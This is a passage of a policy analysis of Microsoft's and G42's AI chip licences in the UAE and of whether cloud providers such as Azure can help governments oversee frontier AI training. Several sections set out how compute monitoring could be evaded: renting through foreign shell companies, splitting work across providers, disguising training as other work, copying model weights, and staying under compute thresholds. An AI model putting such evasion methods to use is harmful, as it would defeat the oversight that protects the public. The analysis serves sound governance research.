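Microsoft did not receive its first licence from the Trump administration until September 2025, and disclosed it in November. Smith said in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) that the company had by then been close to running out of capacity in the UAE.

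### How much compute did Microsoft get?

Microsoft states its UAE capacity in A100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia A100 chips (a 2020 model) that would match the performance of its mix of chips. Licences from the Biden years had let it install the equivalent of 21,500 A100s. The new licences allowed another 60,400, in the form of much newer GB300 chips, bringing the total to 81,900, or 3.8 times the earlier capacity. Semafor describes this as "nearly tripling", which matches the addition alone (2.8 times the earlier capacity) but understates the new total.

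Microsoft hasn't published its conversion rate, so the number of actual chips has to be an estimate. In 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second and each GPU in a GB300 system about 2,500 trillion. One GB300 GPU then counts as eight A100s:

60,400 ÷ 8 ≈ 7,500 GPUs.

US export rules use another measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation and takes the highest result. The GB300 is especially fast at 4 bits, so it counts as twelve A100s on this measure, and the licence covers only about 5,000 GPUs. With 72 GPUs and 142 kilowatts per rack, the chips would draw 10 to 15 megawatts, less than 1% of Bloomberg's figure for all of Microsoft's AI chips.

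The January 2025 rule would probably have allowed these shipments. Its cap of 50,000 H100s equals about 158,000 A100s, so Microsoft's 81,900 would have used about half of the UAE's allowance. Under the exemption for cloud providers, Microsoft would also have been well below the 7% limit. The caps would have limited future growth and other buyers in the UAE more than the chips Microsoft had licensed by then.

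Microsoft's $15.2 billion plan for the UAE from 2023 to 2029 breaks down as follows, in billions of dollars:

| | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in G42 | 1.5 | none | 1.5 |
| Data centers and other capital spending | 4.6 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| Local operating costs and cost of goods sold | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Total | 7.3 | 7.9 | 15.2 |

The $10.1 billion of capital spending is large for the UAE, but at its latest rate Microsoft spends that much worldwide in about three weeks. Some of the money will probably go to G42. In November 2025 the two companies announced a 200-megawatt expansion of data center capacity through Khazna, a G42 subsidiary. Noon Post reports that the companies expect it to start operating before the end of 2026. The GB300s licensed in 2025 would need less than a tenth of those 200 megawatts.

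### Chips for G42 itself

Microsoft owns and operates the chips in those figures. G42 and its customers can use them through Azure, but Microsoft can close an account. If G42 buys chips itself, it controls the machines and chooses the customers.

Washington was slower to let G42 own advanced chips. The first approvals of 2025 left the company out, and in October it told Semafor that its security was good enough to own the chips as well as house them. In November, about two weeks after Microsoft's disclosure, the Commerce Department cleared G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s. If each counts as one GPU, that is about 280,000 A100-equivalents on the 16-bit measure, more than four times Microsoft's new licence and nearly twice the cap in the withdrawn rule. G42 now accounted for most of the advanced compute that the US had approved for the two companies.

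In return, G42 offered to let the US government monitor its data centers. Its plan, the "Common Operating Picture", would continuously verify where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that this would let American officials check that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules.

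The chips are to run in a restricted environment with staff screening, access controls and activity logs. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track how much computing each cluster does. G42's announcement describes much of this as intended, so it is unclear how much was working when the first chips arrived. Almheiri (2026), the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, writes in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that advanced American chips arrived in May 2026. Almheiri expected the first 500 megawatts of the campus to open by the end of that year.

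### War in the Gulf

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded with strikes across the Gulf. In early March, Iranian drones or missiles hit Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain and interrupted banking and payment services, according to Kahn (2026). Another strike damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation in April. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported in September that some customers had lost data permanently. By then Amazon had told customers to move elsewhere and still had no date for completing repairs.

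Iran also named Microsoft's cloud facilities in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel as possible targets. It had not hit any of them directly when an article on longform.social was written, some time after mid-March. Atalan writes in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that Microsoft and Amazon explored moving work from the Gulf to India and Singapore. He points out that physical security at data centres is meant to keep out intruders and does not protect against drones. The physical security in the assurance agreement probably has the same weakness, since the licences were mainly about theft and unauthorised access.

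Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that the strikes did not end the Gulf's AI ambitions. Building has continued, but customers are more cautious. OpenAI was to take a fifth of the campus, including a first cluster under its Stargate programme, but as of September it had not signed a lease, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

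### Chips without a licence

On July 10, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries, citing the country's support for the American campaign against Iran. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows Microsoft, seven other American companies and the UAE government, including its armed forces, to receive advanced AI chips in the country without a licence. Companies not on the approved list still need one.

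G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right, but it expires on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies or the Commerce Department renews their approval. In September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment.

*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) notes that restrictions on prohibited uses and users still apply. But the government writes its detailed security conditions into export licences, which Microsoft's new shipments no longer need. Conditions like those of 2024 will cover the new chips only if the assurance agreement or another undertaking repeats them.

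Democrats in Congress have also asked whether private interests influenced the policy. The July rule provides for favourable review of applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a Trump family business. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). At the February hearing, Democrats brought up that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49% of World Liberty. Helberg replied that Washington wanted to export AI chips anyway. Nobody has established that the payments led to the approvals.

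### What can the safeguards detect?

Supporters say that the Microsoft deal drew G42 away from China, and there is good evidence for this on equipment. G42 removed Huawei's hardware, and Microsoft or an American inspector can check what is in a data center. Financial ties are harder to trace, as the transfer of the 42XFund shows, and an audit of G42 would not cover Sheikh Tahnoon's other firms. Helberg said only that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties.

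It is also uncertain how much China could have offered instead. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for Chinese buyers. That would have left few for a Gulf campus, though Huawei could still have supplied networks and other equipment.

The argument that American operators still ran the chips was correct for Microsoft's licences, but it has been much weaker since November 2025, when G42 received its own, larger approval.

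Critics worry that someone could smuggle chips to China, which is the risk the safeguards cover best. A GB300 rack is hard to smuggle because it weighs more than a ton and needs liquid cooling, and either a location check or a physical count would reveal that one was missing. Smaller servers are easier to move, but inspectors can count those too.

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without moving them by renting computing power. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' fear that G42's computing power could be rented to Beijing. Activity logs show which account used a cluster and for how long, but not who owns the company that opened the account, which could be based in Singapore, for example. G42's planned tracking of computing would have the same gap, since it measures the work and not the customer's ownership. Detecting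 such rentals therefore depends on the know-your-customer checks, whose details are secret.

Theft of a model's weights (its parameters) is harder still to detect, because the thief takes a copy and the hardware count stays the same. Microsoft uses its UAE chips to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which requires copies of the weights on those chips. A model with a trillion parameters of 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Monitoring may catch a large transfer over the network, and encryption and staff screening make theft more difficult, but discovering a theft later doesn't bring the copy back. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, judged in 2024 that developers could not yet protect weights against the most capable state attackers.

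The last objection is that frontier computing power should not be placed in an authoritarian state at all. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. The chips for which Microsoft received export licenses in 2025 raise only a modest concern, because 10 to 15 megawatts is little by the standards of frontier training. The full campus would raise a much greater concern, because its 5 gigawatts would be two and a half times the power of all Microsoft's AI chips today.

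Monitoring offers little protection against the Emirati government itself. The July rule allows the government and armed forces to buy the chips themselves, so they could use them for surveillance or military planning without diverting them from another buyer. Location checks also wouldn't stop the government from taking over a data center on its own territory. The US government could respond by cutting off new chips and support, but chips already installed would keep working for years.

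## Can governments use cloud providers such as Azure to oversee frontier AI?

In the UAE, the US government has relied on Microsoft and G42 to check who uses American chips. Since 2023, researchers and some companies, including Microsoft, have proposed that cloud providers help governments oversee frontier AI more broadly, including models that American companies train in the US. Providers could already do parts of this job, but very little of what has been proposed has become law.

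### Why compute is easier to control than models

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has data, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is different in four ways. It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep from others. It is quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and calculate their speed. Finally, very few companies can make the chips. TSMC manufactures most advanced accelerators, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

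A government could use these properties to see who is developing powerful AI, direct compute toward uses it favours, or enforce bans. The paper's examples include compulsory reports from cloud providers, an international chip registry and a system in which a risky training run needs the consent of several parties. The authors disagree about which of these are desirable, and they warn that control over compute could harm privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power.

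Access to chips is easiest to deny when the chips are rented. A government can block a chip's export, but it can't recall the chip once it has been exported. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time and knows how much compute each customer uses. They therefore prefer supervised cloud access to a complete ban, even for Chinese customers.

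### What providers would do

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose four roles for cloud providers. A provider would secure its data centers to prevent theft of the models inside. It would keep records of who used how much compute, which investigators could consult after an accident. It would verify what customers tell the government, for example by checking a developer's claim to have trained several small models and no large one. And it would enforce the rules by refusing compute to a developer that hadn't notified the government of a large training run.

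Banks must already identify their customers, keep records of transactions and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim propose similar duties for cloud providers, but only above a threshold of computing power high enough to spare ordinary customers. When they wrote, American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

Some of the four roles are more realistic than others. Heim and colleagues consider record keeping highly feasible because providers need most of the information for billing. Heim and colleagues also think current security is probably good enough against opportunistic thieves if customers protect themselves too, but not against persistent experts with ample resources. How feasible verification is depends on what the government wants to know.

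### What Azure can and cannot see

When a company opens an Azure account to train a model, Microsoft learns its name, address and means of payment. To find out who ultimately owns the company, Microsoft has to ask for documents.

The company then reserves chips, and Microsoft knows how many, of which type, in which data center and for how long. A request for 10,000 GPUs on one fast network for three months already suggests training, because few other tasks need that many connected chips for that long.

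While a customer's job is running, Microsoft can measure its electricity use, how busy the chips are and how much data passes over the network. Training usually produces a steady load day and night, with the chips exchanging updates to the model at regular intervals and little traffic leaving the cluster. The load from inference rises and falls with users' daily activity, and requests arrive from outside the cluster. Heim and colleagues think providers could use these signals to tell training from inference, though they list deliberate disguise as an unsolved problem. Reinforcement learning mixes the two, which makes them harder to tell apart even when the customer is honest.

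Microsoft normally can't see a customer's code, training data or model parameters, so it can't tell what the model is for or what it can do. A model for designing proteins and one for designing toxins might look identical from outside. Heim and colleagues say that without direct access to a customer's code and data, providers can't yet confirm what kind of data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. They hope that "confidential computing", in which hardware keeps the work encrypted but can certify facts about it, will eventually make such checks possible without that access.

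Microsoft knows much more when it sells access to a finished model, because it runs the model itself. It can store prompts for up to 30 days and have staff review suspicious ones, unless it has exempted the customer. This helps against misuse of existing models, but Microsoft learns nothing from it about a new model that a customer is training.

The usual objection to giving cloud providers a larger role is privacy. Heim and colleagues reply that providers can determine the type of work and the amount of compute, which matter most for regulation, without reading anything confidential. This is a good answer as long as the rules depend only on the amount of compute.

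### Estimating a training run

American rules and proposals have mostly used a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A provider can estimate a customer's total from its bill:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is often around 40% in large training runs, because chips wait for data and for one another. Take 10,000 GPUs in GB300 systems, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

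10,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵.

The run stays a little below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which it would cross after 116 days. Reaching the threshold takes about 28 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $4 an hour, that would cost about $110 million, so no provider could overlook a customer of this size.

It is harder to tell whether a particular run has crossed the threshold. The total in the example is 5.8 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilization and 9.7 × 10²⁵ at 50%. If the developer trains in an 8-bit format, in which the chips are about twice as fast, the total at 40% utilization is 1.6 × 10²⁶. The provider also can't tell from the bill whether the customer trained one model or ten. A provider can identify the few customers that might be above the threshold, but a regulator would have to get the exact figure from the developer.

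### What Microsoft has asked for

In May 2023 Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which went further than most companies' proposals. It proposed that developers of highly capable models would need a government licence and could train and deploy those models only in licensed data centers. It also adapted the "know your customer" rule for banks into "KY3C", for knowing one's cloud, customers and content. Developers would have to know which cloud their models run on, and for sensitive uses, whoever deals directly with the customers would have to know who they are. The public should also be able to recognise AI-generated content.

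The plan suited Microsoft because Azure already had the security staff and lawyers that a licence would require, while a smaller competitor might not. A developer with its own machines would have had to license them or rent from a company like Microsoft. The proposal still has merit, because large, well-protected data centers are harder to steal from and a regulator can supervise a few providers more easily than hundreds.

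Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 is narrower. The company tests whether its own most capable models could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or act with advanced autonomy, and promises to hold back a model if it can't reduce a high risk. The framework has no comparable checks for models that customers train on Azure.

The company's lobbying has also moved away from licensing. In May 2025 Brad Smith asked the Senate for faster building permits, more electricians and simpler export rules. The next month the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Microsoft and other large technology companies were urging the Senate to block state AI laws for ten years. The Senate refused. In November 2025 Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would make chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of that year's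 defence bill. Microsoft was short of chips at the time, so this policy also suited its commercial interest.

Microsoft's interests diverge from the US government's where oversight would frighten customers. Many of Azure's customers are foreign companies and governments, and some already worry about American access to their data. Microsoft can therefore accept having to check customers' identities more easily than having to tell the US government what they are doing.

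### What the law requires

| Measure | Who has the duty | What triggers it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developers and owners of large clusters | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster capable of 10²⁰ a second | Revoked January 2025 |
| US customer-identification rule | American cloud providers | Foreign customers | Proposed January 2024, not final |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Developers | 10²⁵ operations | Applies since August 2025 |
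| California's SB 53 | Developers | 10²⁶ operations | In effect since January 2026 |
| US remote-access rule | Exporters of chips, including data center operators | Large capacity for Chinese and some other customers | In force since November 19, 2026 |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, the results of safety tests and how they protected their models' parameters. Owners of very large clusters, equivalent to about 40,000 of the GPUs in the example, had to report the clusters' location and size. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

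The customer-identification rule stems from an order that Trump signed in January 2021, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers (Justia, 2024). Biden's order added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) explains. Revoking Biden's order removed the basis for the reports but left the 2021 order in place, though that order has not yet led to a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, written in 2026 by a seller of identity checks, treats it as unfinished. Providers would get a year to comply, so a final rule published today would not bind them before December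 2027.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough compute for a frontier model and to be able to shut those customers down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, places no such duties on cloud providers.

Export law has gone further, though for years the US government held that renting out compute was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an official opinion of 2009. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia. The government first addressed this by attaching conditions to chip sales. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires certain licence applicants to list remote users from China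 and seven other places, and requires the buyer of the chips to screen for unauthorised users.

The November rule is more general. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that takes on a large Chinese customer after installing its chips may need a licence too. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17,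 2027 to get one, and the government is accepting comments until January 19.

A GPU in a GB300 system counts for about 60,000 units, so the limit is around 200 GPUs, or three racks. At the speed assumed above, these would take 16 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model, but only those whose owners it targets. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect ownership. That should help detect hidden Chinese ownership, a weak point of the UAE safeguards. But the rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it apparently doesn't cover chips in American data centers. It also places no duty on a provider whose American customer is training a dangerous model.

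### When Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's Dutch data centers held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after a first review, the company had said it found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms.

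Microsoft hired outside lawyers for a second review, and on September 25 Smith announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. He said the reviewers had not looked at the customer's data. Microsoft's business records, including those on storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services, had supported parts of the reporting.

A provider can therefore enforce its terms against a government, and quickly. But Microsoft had the records all along and didn't understand what they meant until journalists told it. Storing a lot of data is not suspicious in itself for a defence ministry. This limits the reply to the privacy objection, because Microsoft could see the amount of use without reading anything confidential, but not the purpose, which was what broke its terms. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands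 within days of the August article and planned to take it to Amazon's cloud, so the cutoff may have caused it little trouble beyond the move itself.

A large training run would be harder to move than the storage and existing AI services involved in the case. Even so, a government that wants providers to detect dangerous uses will need whistleblowers, journalists or intelligence agencies to tell the providers where to look.

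### The joint safety board

Microsoft had far better access to OpenAI than a cloud provider usually has to a customer. The two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve their most capable models before release. The board could consider test results and planned uses that would not appear on a bill.

Microsoft tested a model before the board had reviewed it at least once. In late 2022, it tried an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, with some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the tests to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that they had used GPT-4, then confirmed it and said that the board later gave its approval.

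OpenAI also didn't consistently respect the safety board. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when a director asked for proof, it turned out to have approved only one. Microsoft is not publicly known to have used the safety board to stop an OpenAI release. The board's deliberations are secret, so it may have demanded changes in private. But the known record doesn't suggest that a supplier with full access will restrain a customer whose product it is eager to sell.

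### A supplier that is also investor and competitor

Microsoft supplies and partly owns OpenAI, so it would lose a great deal by cutting off OpenAI's compute over a broken safety rule. It might be tempted to cut off Anthropic, in which it has a smaller stake, or developers in which it has none, because it sells competing models. Detailed records of a competitor's training runs would also be commercially valuable to Microsoft.

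In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI and three other companies to hand over information about partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. A year later, its staff reported that such deals can give the cloud provider sensitive technical and business information and can make it harder for the developer to switch providers. The report imposed no requirements or penalties. According to press reports, the FTC also opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in November 2024 that included its cloud and AI businesses.

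Britain's Competition and Markets Authority spent more than a year deciding whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had not gained control, so the merger rules did not apply. It stressed that it had not found the partnership harmless to competition.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge both inquiries but expect oversight duties to have little effect on competition, since only the largest providers and customers would be involved. This addresses the concern about small companies better than the concern about Microsoft. A partial remedy is to take away the provider's discretion by specifying in law what it must record and when it must refuse service. The provider would send its records to a regulator, which would also inspect the provider. Banks also profit from the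 customers they must report, and that system works, to the extent that it does, because banks are fined for not reporting.

### Several clouds and private data centers

A developer can divide its work so that no provider sees all of it. Splitting a single training run between companies is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a developer could train the base model on Azure and do the reinforcement learning on Amazon's machines. OpenAI now buys compute from several providers for ordinary business reasons, so Microsoft no longer sees all of its largest customer's computing. Heim and colleagues propose standard reports that a regulator could add up across providers. The November rule adds up capacity only across linked data centers, so a Chinese company could apparently rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected ones.

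Google, Meta and xAI train on their own machines, so no outside provider can report on them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to compute that a company uses internally, but the developer would then be reporting on itself, which removes the advantage of an intermediary.

Two recent proposals seek information directly from the developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes how the company divides its compute and announces plans to let outside evaluators work inside it, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want every AI company to log all its compute in GPU-hours, along with the type of work, the user and the model. They concede that companies under pressure could cheat the basic version, and estimate that further auditing could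 limit the error to about 6%. Cloud providers could still help by checking the logged hours against the hours they billed.

### Falling training compute

The most serious objection is that dangerous models may stop needing conspicuous amounts of compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and credited better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that some of these models set new performance records. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss all the models trained below it, however accurately a cloud provider counted operations.

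The obvious response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), which reports remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

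A run of 10²⁵ operations takes less than 12 days on 10,000 of the GPUs in the example, or about four months on 1,000, and costs around $11 million at the same price. A provider would still notice, but many more customers buy on that scale, and small private clusters could do the run undetected. The GPUs that Microsoft received permission to take to the UAE in 2025, if there are about 7,500, could perform 10²⁶ operations in five months. That would be enough for a developer with Anthropic's methods to train a model like most of this year's Claude models, so the shipment is more significant than one would expect from its power draw of 10 to 15 megawatts.

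backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, and the strongest may have needed more than 10²⁶.

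Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a frontier developer needs much more of it for developing better algorithms through experiments and for serving millions of users than for a single training run. A cloud provider can therefore recognise a leading developer by its total use, even when no single run stands out. The provider is much less likely to recognise a small group that copies published methods and trains one dangerous model on a thousand rented chips.
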